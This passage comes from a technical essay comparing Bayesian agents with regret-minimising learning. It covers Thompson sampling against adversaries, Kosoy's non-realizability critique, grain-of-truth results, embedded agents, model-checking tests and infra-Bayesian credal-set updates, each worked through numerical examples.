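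The competitive-ratio policy experiments at a rate its designer fixes in advance, whereas the Bayesian agent experiments when the expected gain from the information exceeds the expected loss from experimenting. The Bayesian agent can also decide not to experiment if a mistake would be permanent. It can handle opponents with long memories too. If one of its hypotheses describes an opponent that requires one cooperative move for every past defection, the agent can calculate whether making those moves is worthwhile.

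All this depends on the prior. An agent that considers only opponents whose moves don't depend on its own will defect at every stage, even though it updates and plans perfectly. Exact planning also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to evaluate its choice after every possible history, and in the prisoner's dilemma the number of histories quadruples at each stage.

### How exponential weights resembles Bayesian updating

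Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the latest observation. The exponential weights algorithm multiplies the weight of each action by $e^{\eta g}$, where g is the reward it would have earned. If g is the logarithm of that probability and the learning rate η is 1, the two rules are identical, and the regret bound for log loss is the one given above.

With ordinary rewards, η is usually far below 1. Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, describe the learning rate as making the rule give the data less weight than Bayes' rule would. In the running example of 10,000 stages, the best η is about 0.03. Setting it to 1 would raise the bound on regret from 74 to about 1,251 rescaled units, because an agent that reacts so strongly to each observation is nearly predictable.

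### Thompson sampling against an adversary

Another Bayesian method, Thompson sampling (1933), avoids being predictable by randomising. It plays each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. To do this, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

*Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction* (Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour, 2020) studies the method on the task of guessing the next bit of an arbitrary sequence. The learner behaves as though the bits came from a coin, with all biases equally likely at first. A Bayes-optimal agent with this prior would always guess whichever bit has been more common so far, which is the predictable rule that failed Bob. The Thompson sampler instead draws a bias from its posterior and guesses 1 if the draw exceeds one half. After 60 ones and 40 zeros, it guesses 0 about 2 percent of the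 time. When the counts are equal, it guesses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

This is enough to keep its regret at order √T on every sequence, although the prior is false for nearly all of them. Lewi and colleagues identify the worst sequences by working out how regret changes when two neighbouring bits are swapped. The worst sequences are made of pairs, each containing one 0 and one 1 in either order, until one kind of bit runs out and only the other kind is left. This keeps the counts level for as long as possible. The easiest sequences have all the more common bits first, and regret on them stays below a constant. Over 10,000 bits, the worst sequence gives a regret of just under 80 errors.

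A better prior halves this. In *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) look for the exact rule with the smallest worst-case regret when the agent sees the rewards of all its actions. For two actions, Thomas Cover found in 1965 that the hardest opponent tosses a fair coin at each stage to decide which action earns 1 and which earns 0. Gravin and colleagues show that the only optimal rule is to choose each action with the probability that it would finish in the lead if Nature played Cover's strategy from then on. Its worst-case regret is about $\sqrt{T/2\pi}$, or 40 errors over 10,000 stages, compared with a bound of 59 for exponential weights.

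The rule is especially simple when the game ends with a fixed probability δ after each stage. If one action leads by d, the agent plays the other with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\xi^{\,d},\qquad \xi=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-(1-\delta)^2}}{1-\delta},$$

where ξ is now just a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Bob's marriage has a one in 10,000 chance of ending each evening. Then ξ is about 0.986. If his wife has wanted tea 50 times more often than coffee, he serves tea with probability 0.75. With a lead of 200, he serves it with probability 0.97.

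Gravin and colleagues also prove that the hardest opponent is always "balanced", meaning that every action has the same expected reward at each stage. Every policy therefore earns the same on average against it, so all policies are Bayes-optimal. They are tied under the prior, as b and c are at p = 2/27. Choosing Thompson sampling from among them also protects the agent from all other opponents.

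With three actions, the hardest opponent tosses a coin to decide whether to reward the leading action or the other two. The optimal rule again plays each action with the probability that it will finish first. This rule differs from exponential weights and from any mixture of exponential weights rules with different learning rates. With four or more actions, the hardest opponent does not always have a simple description.

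### Prior regret and excess regret

Terenin and Negrea extend the method to more actions by giving up exact optimality. Their agent has a prior over the reward tables Nature might produce in future. At each stage it draws one imaginary future from the prior, adds the rewards in it to each action's real total so far, and plays the action with the highest total.

On any real sequence y, they split the agent's regret into two parts:

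$$R(y)=\underbrace{R(\text{prior})}_{\text{prior regret}}+\underbrace{E(y)}_{\text{excess regret}}.$$

The prior regret is the regret the agent would expect if Nature drew its rewards from the prior. The excess regret is the agent's regret on the real sequence minus the prior regret. It can be negative when the sequence is easier than the prior suggests.

If the prior is balanced, no policy can reduce the prior regret. When the prior uses only rewards that Nature could produce, that regret is therefore a lower bound on the regret any policy can guarantee. This suggests an unusual way to choose a prior, which is to find one under which the agent expects to do as badly as possible and then check that the excess regret is of the same order as the prior regret. If it is, the agent achieves the best possible worst-case rate.

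For N actions with rewards between −1 and 1, Terenin and Negrea use independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for every action and stage. Their two bounds are

$$\text{prior regret}\le\sigma\sqrt{2T\ln N},\qquad \text{excess regret}\le\frac{2}{\sigma}\sqrt{2T\ln N}.$$

A larger σ makes the imaginary futures more varied, so the agent is less predictable but slower to favour a good action. The sum is smallest at σ = √2, where it equals $4\sqrt{T\ln N}$. The paper gives $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ with σ = 1/√2, which doesn't follow from these two bounds, but the rate is the same. In the running example with 10,000 stages, this agent would play c about 63 percent of the time after 100 stages of s₁. Its bound is nearly three times that of exponential weights. The approach is attractive because it extends to a continuous range of actions, where the agent can't keep a separate weight for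 each one.

The minimax theorem can also show that a suitable policy exists without anyone having to find the prior. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) studies an agent whose adversary chooses its goals and starting states. The proof first bounds the regret of a Thompson sampler that knows the adversary's random strategy. The minimax theorem then implies that if an agent can meet a bound against every strategy it is told in advance, a single agent can meet the same bound against all of them without knowing which it faces.

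### A prior nobody has to believe

These results bring the two camps close together, but with priors that no longer express what the agent thinks is likely. If Bob believed that a fair coin decided between tea and coffee every evening, he would have no reason to record his wife's wishes. The optimal rule has him record them because the coin might not be fair. In Terenin and Negrea's prior, nearly half of the imaginary rewards fall outside the range from −1 to 1, so the agent knows before the game begins that its prior is wrong.

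With a prior chosen in this way, the agent also loses the Bayesian's advantage against a reactive Nature, because the imaginary futures do not depend on what the agent does and the guarantee is for ordinary regret. Against tit for tat, Terenin and Negrea's agent moves towards defection like every other low-regret policy. To earn nearly 4 a stage, it needs a prior that gives some weight to opponents who copy its moves.

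## How a Bayesian model of the environment fails, and how to notice

A designer may have no sound way to choose a prior that covers the true environment. Monderer and Tennenholtz doubt that a designer has grounds for any prior when the environment can change arbitrarily. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argues that no usable list of hypotheses includes a true description of the real world.

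### No grounds for a prior

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows a fixed probabilistic law. Monderer and Tennenholtz think a designer can do without this assumption. They argue that a designer who knows nothing about the payoffs or how Nature picks states should require good results against anything Nature might do.

A Bayesian agent that expresses this ignorance by treating all sequences of states as equally likely can't learn. In a game with two states, half of the sequences that begin with any given history continue with s₁ and half with s₂, so the agent gives s₁ a probability of one half whatever it has seen. In the running example, a yields 6 in both states, b yields 50 in s₁ and 5 in s₂, and c yields 100 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. The agent plays c. After a million stages of s₂ it still plays c and earns 1, when a would earn 6. An agent can learn only if its prior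 favours some patterns over others, and Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer has no reason to favour any.

This is a good objection to treating the prior as a belief. It is a weaker objection to Bayesian policies, because a designer can also choose a prior for the guarantee it provides. It also applies only when the designer is ignorant of the environment. Ten years of records from similar environments provide some grounds for a prior, and a policy that ignores them loses whatever useful information they contain.

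### A list without the truth on it

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), an essay that introduces Kosoy's approach, argues that real problems are almost never realizable. An agent cannot consider every possible environment, so it has to start from a limited list of hypotheses, and the world is too complex for any hypothesis on a practical list to describe it exactly.

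The argument is strongest when the world contains the agent. A Bayesian agent computes with all its hypotheses, so it needs more computation than any one of them. If it compares a thousand programs that each take a second to make a forecast, it needs at least a thousand seconds, and a world containing this agent takes longer to compute than any program on the list. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, Kosoy gave a second reason why an agent can't have a perfect model of itself: it could look up the model's prediction of its next action and do the opposite. The same difficulty arises if the world contains copies of the agent, improved versions of it, or someone who can predict it. Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. All their hypotheses are simple, so they give this claim a probability of one, and no evidence can change that.

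Kosoy adds that a Bayesian agent has no guarantees when its hypotheses don't include the true environment, unless the environment settles into a stable statistical pattern. This is right about the theorems on accurate forecasts, which need a grain of truth in the prior. But the agent's log loss is still guaranteed to stay close to that of its best hypothesis. The harm therefore depends on how poor that hypothesis is, and on whether forecasts of that quality are good enough to act on.

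The usual response to non-realizability is to seek guarantees, such as regret bounds, that assume nothing about the environment and only compare the agent with a given class of rivals. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that such guarantees are often hard to obtain. Many natural problems in supervised learning are easy when the hypothesis class contains the truth but computationally intractable when it may not. In reinforcement learning, problems without this assumption usually need too much data as well.

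One reader of the essay objected that a learner doesn't always have to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points and links. One hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other is that it is the size of the largest group with no links between them. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number for large networks. But the learner can find out which hypothesis is right by asking for the number of a single network, one with n points in which every pair is linked. The first hypothesis predicts n and the second predicts 1. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole list of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

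Kosoy accepted the point but thought it mostly immaterial because, outside contrived examples, a list that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. The objection would rescue Bayesian agents only if a designer could, in practice, write down a list that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. Designers build learners because they don't know most of the relevant facts, so the list has to be broad and can't have the answers built in. Kosoy didn't mention that the learner in the example still can't work out the number for a new network of a thousand points, even though it now knows which rule is true. An agent whose reward depended on that number would therefore be little better off.

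A Bayesian agent may still perform well when its list of hypotheses omits the true environment, because some decisions don't require an exact model. Two small examples show when the omission leads to poor performance.

### A coin with doubling runs

In the essay's first example, an agent forecasts a coin by Laplace's rule, the formula given earlier for independent draws with an unknown chance. After H heads in N flips, it gives heads a probability of (H+1)/(N+2). But the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads 4 times, tails 8 times and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 15 flips the agent has seen 5 heads and 10 tails, so it gives heads a probability of 6/17, or 35 percent. The next 16 flips are all heads, which raises the probability to 22/33, and then 32 tails follow. The forecast swings between about one third and two thirds forever, and it favors each side most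 strongly just before a long run of the other.

One might expect an agent that bets on these forecasts to do much worse than the best fixed bet. Suppose it guesses the likelier side before every flip, tosses a fair coin when the two sides are level, and scores 1 for each correct guess:

| Run | Heads and tails before the run | Right | Wrong | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
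| 2 tails | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 heads | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 tails | 5 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 heads | 5 and 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The agent scores 18.5 on average over these 31 flips, which is 16 plus half of the 5 level flips. Always guessing heads would have scored 21, so the agent's regret is only 2.5.

This agent's expected regret is exactly half the number of flips that began with the two sides tied. While one side leads, a correct guess adds 1 to both the agent's score and the leading side's total, and a wrong guess adds nothing to either. When the sides are tied, the leading total rises by 1 whichever side comes up, and the agent scores a half on average. Each run contains one such flip, so after 20 runs, or more than a million flips, the expected regret is 10. The agent's forecasts are terrible, but it scores almost as well as the best fixed bet.

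A coin that alternates between heads and tails has the opposite effect, making the agent's forecasts look more reasonable and its bets much worse. The essay treats this as a mild failure because Laplace's rule settles on one half, the best forecast the agent's assumptions allow. But heads and tails are tied after every second flip, so the agent's regret grows as T/4.

Low regret on the doubling runs is also a modest achievement, because the best fixed bet wins at most about two thirds of the time. An agent that guessed a repeat of the last flip would be wrong only about once per run.

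The cost is higher if someone else chooses the bets. Suppose that at each of the 16 heads an opponent buys from the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, at the price the agent considers fair. The first ticket costs 6/17 and pays 1, so the agent loses 11/17. Over the whole run it loses

$$\frac{11}{17}+\frac{11}{18}+\dots+\frac{11}{32}\approx 7.5.$$

Had it bet 1 at even odds on the side it thought likelier, it would have gained 5 over the same flips.

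### A predictor who chooses the question

The essay's second example gives the opponent more power. There are two unrelated yes-or-no questions, A and B, and the agent thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega asks one of them. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1, so at even chances a bet is worth 0.05. However, Omega knows the true answers and can predict what the agent would say to each question. It asks one that the agent will get wrong, if there is one. The agent would get both right only a quarter of the time, so its expected payoff is

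$$\tfrac14\times1.1-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475.$$

The essay calls this a Dutch book, a set of bets that looks fair but guarantees a loss. The loss here isn't strictly guaranteed, since the agent still wins a quarter of the rounds. But over 100 rounds it loses 47.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so it is extremely unlikely to come out ahead.

An agent falls into this trap if it assigns the answers and Omega's choice a single set of probabilities that doesn't depend on how it bets. For any question Omega asks, the agent then gives one of the two answers a probability of at least one half, so a bet on that answer seems to be worth at least 0.05. If the agent learns which answer Omega's questions tend to have and changes its bets, Omega changes its questions too.

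A Bayesian can reply that these are the wrong probabilities, and that the agent should treat Omega's choice as correlated with its own. To do so, the agent only has to accept that its betting habits influence which question Omega asks, as they do in the story. It doesn't have to accept, as the essay claims, an odd causal structure in which the bet influences the true answer. Each of the agent's hypotheses gives probabilities for what it will see after each action, and "any bet wins with probability 1/4" is a valid hypothesis. Under it, betting is worth −0.475 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses.

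The agent can also learn this. To break even, it has to win about 47.6 percent of its bets. If it starts by treating all win rates as equally likely and loses its first bet, its estimate of its win rate falls to one third and it stops betting. An agent whose prior is equivalent to having already won 50 of 100 bets would stop after about 11 typical rounds, having lost about 5 units. Kosoy's remedy, which replaces the single distribution with a credal set, also leads the agent to refuse to bet.

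The agent can do better than refusing if it has a coin whose tosses Omega can't predict. If it answers by tossing the coin after hearing the question, it will be right half the time, whichever question Omega asks, and will gain 0.05 on average.

An agent can't handle every predictor just by modeling the correlation between its choice and the prediction. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that first learns that the coin landed heads sees no reason to pay, even if it treats its choice as evidence about Omega's prediction. An agent that chooses its whole policy before the toss expects to make $499,950 by being willing to pay. A Bayesian can therefore succeed too, but it has to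 commit to a policy in advance, and its hypotheses must describe how Omega responds to policies.

Kosoy regards all such problems as cases of non-realizability, because an agent with an exact model of someone who can predict it would also have an exact model of itself. That is true, but to refuse a losing bet, the agent needs only a crude hypothesis about how often it loses, not an exact model of Omega. The example is a convincing argument against models that leave out any dependence on the agent's choices, but a much weaker one against Bayesian methods in general.

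### When two learners model each other

Omega can predict the agent, and the agent does not try to predict Omega in detail. If both players try to learn each other's strategies, each needs a list that contains the other's best replies. Finding such lists is called the grain-of-truth problem.

A small list of strategies can contain a best reply to the other player's strategy, whatever probabilities a player puts on the strategies in the list. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recall Kalai and Lehrer's example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on the list cooperates until some stage, or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. If a player expects the other to start defecting at stage 50, its best reply is to start at stage 49, which is another strategy on the list.

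*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) proves that, in a large class of games, the players' lists can't be rich, allow the players to learn, and contain the players' best replies all at once. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Ignoring randomised strategies, let σ be the matching player's best reply to its beliefs, and suppose the other player's list contains σ. If the lists are rich enough to include simple variations, such as a strategy with heads and tails swapped, then the matching player's list contains the strategy that always shows the opposite of σ. Against that strategy, the matching player should learn to predict what comes next and start winning. But σ loses to it at every stage, which contradicts the assumption that σ is a best reply.

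Norman (2022), in *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games*, replies that Nachbar requires too much. Players need to be able to learn only the strategies on their lists that somebody would have a reason to play. This weaker requirement removes the contradiction in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a different obstacle, which restricting the lists doesn't remove. It arises in games where the players don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose a player of matching pennies earns 1 for matching on heads and 1.1 for matching on tails. The player is indifferent between the two only if it thinks the other will show heads with probability exactly 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. If its forecast is 0.52 or 0.53, one side is strictly better, and it plays that side for certain.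 At any stage there are only finitely many histories, so a player has only finitely many possible forecasts. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that one of these forecasts equals the required value is zero. The players therefore never randomise. But if each plays one side for certain and predicts the other well, the player who is about to lose should switch sides, which makes the other's prediction wrong.

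This simple version assumes that players care only about the next round. Foster and Young extend it to patient players and to every way of learning from observed actions, Bayesian or not. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other. An observer may not notice this failure, because the overall frequencies of heads and tails can still approach those of a Nash equilibrium.

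### What reflective oracles solve

If each player tries to find a best reply by running the other's program, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. A reflective oracle, a theoretical device from 2015, removes the need for this simulation. A program can query the oracle about whether a program, possibly itself, will produce a given output with a probability above some number p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

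Random answers let the oracle avoid the usual paradox of self-reference. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

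Wyeth and colleagues consider every strategy that a program can carry out with such an oracle. This class includes every computable strategy, as well as best replies to beliefs that cover the whole class. To choose between two actions, a player can ask the oracle which is worth more, and if they are worth the same, the oracle's random answer decides. Bayesian players never need to randomise for their own benefit, but these random answers let them approach the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. In any computable repeated game with known payoffs, these players eventually play almost as if they were in a Nash equilibrium. With Thompson sampling, each player's strategy comes close to a best reply even when the players don't know the game.

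The impossibility theorems don't apply, because the class breaks their assumptions. Nachbar's theorem assumes that every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, one whose every action the randomised strategy would also play with at least some fixed probability. With the oracle, a program can do the opposite of the first program at stage 1, of the second at stage 2 and so on through all programs, so it has no such counterpart. Foster and Young's theorem assumes payoffs drawn from a continuous range, which a countable class of games can't provide. The oracle's answers about programs that never finish are also partly unconstrained. These answers affect the players' beliefs and can make two actions worth exactly the same.

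*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that such an oracle is far from a practical tool, since no program can compute one. For at least one reflective oracle, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but it can't detect when they have settled. All players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. They describe the grain-of-truth problem as solved, while Kosoy and Pathak still call it open. The mathematical question of whether a rich class can contain its own best replies has been answered, but nobody has a broad class whose learners run on ordinary computers and belong to the class themselves.

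### Agents inside their environment

AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has about the broadest list of possible environments anyone has proposed. It considers every environment that a program can describe, in a loose sense, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. But AIXI itself is harder to compute than anything on the list, so the list does not include a world with a second AIXI in it.

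The most direct remedy is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same method it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study such an agent, which treats its actions and observations as a single sequence. They test it on an environment that repeats the agent's last action as the next observation. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes, because one of its hypotheses always predicts the observation correctly. For the new agent, some sequence of actions makes the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct observations, taken over all stages, fall to zero. The agent weights its hypotheses partly by how well they predict its actions, even though those actions have nothing to do with how the environment works.

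The agent can avoid much of this failure with a small change, rescaling its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. With rescaling, the agent learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. Also, in their negative result an adversary can pick the actions, and the agent might never pick such a harmful sequence itself.

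Meulemans and colleagues go further and let each hypothesis describe a whole universe, including the agent. The agent's own choices then become evidence about other agents that resemble it. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the earlier payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 6 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating against a defector. If it thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability r, its expected payoff is 1 + 3r from cooperating and 6 − 4r from defecting, so it should cooperate if r is above 5/7. An agent whose prior favours short descriptions tends to expect such similarity, because it takes less space to describe one program and say that it runs twice than to describe two different programs.

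This formalizes the Bayesian's reply to Omega, since the agent's model now includes the link between its choices and everyone else's. However, Meulemans and colleagues also rely on reflective oracles to ensure a grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter consider oracles an excellent approach to embeddedness, but point out that an agent with unlimited computing power is a poor model for one that can improve itself. A real agent inside its environment still has to work with a list of hypotheses that omits the true one.

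### How to notice

An agent can check whether its observations are typical of what its model predicts, even though it can't directly check whether the true environment is among its hypotheses.

Calibration is the simplest check. The agent groups its forecasts by the probability it gave and compares each group with how often the event happened. During the first 1,023 flips of the coin with doubling runs, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability between 33 and 40 percent (excluding exactly 40) on 257 flips. The coin lands heads on only 37 of them, or 14 percent. But on the 190 flips where the forecast is above 60 percent, it lands heads 59 percent of the time, which looks almost right. The failure is obvious if the agent also groups the flips by the previous result. After heads, the coin lands heads 336 times out of 341, and after tails only 4 times out of 681. A calibration check should therefore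 group forecasts by anything the agent knew when it made them, as well as by the probability it gave.

Comparing log loss with a few simple rivals gives a sharper test. One rival here is a forecaster who always says 50 percent. Another applies Laplace's rule to whether each flip repeats the last one:

| Flips | Laplace's rule | Always 50 percent | Laplace's rule for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
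| 31 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 14.3 |
| 1,023 | 654 | 709 | 57 |

Comparing the agent with the 50 percent forecaster doesn't reveal the model's failure, because Laplace's rule never does much worse than forecasting any fixed chance of heads. But after 31 flips, the other rival has given the observed sequence about 835 times the probability that the agent gave it.

The agent can tell how seriously to take such a lead. Let ξ be its own forecasts and ρ those of a rival it chose in advance. If ξ were correct, the ratio of the two probabilities would have an expected value of at most 1 at every stage, and a standard inequality then gives

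$$\Pr\nolimits_{\xi}\Bigl(\frac{\rho(\text{data})}{\xi(\text{data})}\ge c\ \text{ at some stage}\Bigr)\;\le\;\frac1c.$$

Under the agent's own model, the probability that the ratio would ever reach 835 was at most 1 in 835. The agent can check the ratio after every flip without weakening the test, and it can test several rivals at once by averaging their ratios. It can also include the rivals on its list from the start. If both versions of Laplace's rule had started with equal weight, the one for repeats would have had 99.9 percent of the weight after 31 flips.

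The same test works against Omega. If the agent expects to win half its bets and the rival model predicts that it will win a quarter, the ratio reaches 1,000 after about 53 rounds. By then the agent has lost about 25 units.

Regret against fixed actions measures how much reward an agent loses by using a wrong model, but it can be low even when the model is bad. On the coin with doubling runs, regret is only 5 guesses after 1,023 flips. Against Omega, regret is high. An agent that always bets on yes loses about 47.5 units in 100 rounds, while refusing would have lost nothing and always betting on no would have gained 57.5 on the same questions. Switching to no would still be a mistake, because Omega would predict the change and ask different questions. High regret is a sign that the model is wrong, but the action that looks best in hindsight may not solve the problem.

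An agent that sees only its own rewards can't calculate its regret, but if it sometimes plays other actions at random, it can estimate that regret as Exp3 does.

Calibration and log loss also miss errors about actions the agent never takes. The agent that earned 5 a stage from action 0 and never tried action 1 correctly predicted every reward it received. It would pass both tests forever, even if action 1 gave a reward of 10.

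## Hypotheses that describe the environment only in part

An agent's list is more likely to contain a true hypothesis if the hypotheses are less specific. For example, one hypothesis might be that s₁ occurs with a probability of at least 5 percent at every stage. This doesn't specify how the probability changes over time or whether Nature reacts to the agent. Many complicated environments satisfy the hypothesis, and the agent doesn't need to be able to describe any of them.

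A hypothesis that describes the environment only in part permits a set of probability distributions and assigns no probabilities to its members. If the set is closed and convex, it is called a credal set. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses use credal sets instead of single distributions.

### Choosing by the worst permitted distribution

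Let h(a) be the credal set that hypothesis h gives for action a. The agent judges each action by the lowest expected reward that h permits, and picks the action for which this is highest:

$$v_h(a)=\min_{P\in h(a)}\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{reward}],\qquad V_h=\max_a v_h(a).$$

In the running example, a pays 6 in both states, b pays 50 in s₁ and 5 in s₂, and c pays 100 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. The worst-case values under four hypotheses are:

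| Permitted chance of s₁ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | **6** | 5 | 1 |
| At least 5% | 6 | **7.25** | 5.95 |
| At least 10% | 6 | 9.5 | **10.9** |
| Exactly 50% | 6 | 27.5 | **50.5** |

If any state may occur, Nature can always choose the worst one, so $V_h$ is the safety level, or the mixed safety level if the agent may also randomise, as Bob does when he tosses a coin between tea and coffee. If each credal set contains a single distribution, the minimum has no effect, and the problem is the ordinary stochastic bandit, where each action has a fixed average reward. Hypotheses between these two extremes let a designer use partial knowledge without making up what they don't know.

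Credal sets can also explain some choices that no prior can. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) discusses Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour less if the ball comes from the second urn. With any prior, the values of the two bets on the second urn must add up to $100, so they can't both be below $50. A person who allows any chance of red from 40 to 60 percent, and values each bet by its worst case, values both at $40.

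Requiring the set to be closed and convex involves no loss of generality. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions lies between their expected rewards, so adding mixtures to a set never changes its worst-case expected reward.

### The robust bandit game

An agent usually has to learn which partial hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak call this problem a robust bandit. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which, h*, is true. Each round then has four steps:

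1. The agent picks an action.
2. Nature sees the action and picks any distribution in the credal set that h* gives for it.
3. Chance draws an outcome from that distribution, and the agent sees it.
4. The agent calculates its reward from the action and the outcome, using a formula it already knows.

Nature may choose differently every round and may take the whole history into account. The agent's regret is measured against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis:

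$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{reward}_t\Bigr].$$

This is a lower benchmark than the best fixed action in hindsight. If the true hypothesis is "at least 5 percent", an agent that always plays b has no regret. This is true even if s₁ occurs in half the rounds, in which case b averages 27.5 and c would have averaged 50.5. Kosoy presents the weaker benchmark as the tradeoff for assuming less about the environment.

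When there are only a few actions, an existing algorithm is enough to meet this benchmark. In every round, Nature must give the best action under h* an expected reward of at least $V_{h^*}$. Playing that action throughout would therefore earn an expected total of at least $TV_{h^*}$, and a policy with low ordinary regret comes close to this total. Exp3 is such a policy, and it doesn't need to know the list of hypotheses. Over 10,000 rounds of the running example, it averages at least $V_{h^*}-2.5$ per round.

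Exp3's bound gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many actions. Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The hypothesis says that residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but not how they divide them between the beach and the cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. In the worst case, everyone drives through the junction with the longer wait, so it is safest to give both junctions the same timings. The best timings still depend on the average number of trips, which the city has to learn.

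Partial hypotheses can also describe opponents that react. Let one "action" be a plan for ten stages of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for cooperating with a defector and 2 for mutual defection. Suppose the hypothesis is that an opponent defects at most once against an agent that cooperates throughout. Steady cooperation then earns at least 1 + 9 × 4 = 37. The hypothesis doesn't restrict how the opponent responds to any other plan, so steady defection could earn as little as 20. If the hypothesis is on the list, a learner with low regret must average nearly 3.7 per stage against tit for tat and any other opponent that fits the hypothesis, while policies with low ordinary regret at each stage end up near 2.

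### An update that keeps the branches ruled out

Bayes' rule discards the outcomes that didn't happen. So if an agent applies it to each distribution in a credal set and then looks at the worst case, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to make.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $100. If not, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow and then bets on red or black, again for $100. These are the expected winnings at the two extremes:

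| | 60 black, no yellow | 60 yellow, no black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw: plan to bet on red | 33.3 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Before the draw: plan to bet on black | 66.7 | 66.7 | **66.7** |
| After "not yellow", by Bayes' rule: red | 33.3 | 100 | **33.3** |
| After "not yellow", by Bayes' rule: black | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |

The agent plans to bet on black, because it then wins with every ball that isn't red. Once it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it switches to red, although nothing surprising has happened. The switch lowers the overall plan's guarantee from $66.7 to $33.3.

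The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount of reward. Its value for a reward function f is λE_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event L, each pair changes as follows:

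$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)f)\bigr).$$

Here L equals 1 on histories consistent with the observation and 0 on the rest. The first part leaves the weights of the consistent histories unchanged. The second part adds the expected reward from the inconsistent histories to b.

For the urn with 60 yellow balls, learning "not yellow" leaves a weight of 1/3, all on red, and b becomes 66.7, the value of the agent's earlier chance of drawing yellow. A bet on black is now worth 0 + 66.7. For the urn with no yellow balls, b stays at 0 and a bet on black is still worth 66.7. The worst case for black therefore remains 66.7, and the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling puts the values on a standard scale without changing their order.

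If the set contains only one pair, b is the same whatever the agent does next, and the rule leads to the same choices as Bayes' rule. With several pairs, b can determine which pair is the worst case. Unlike a Bayesian, the agent therefore has to know what it would have earned in situations that never arose.

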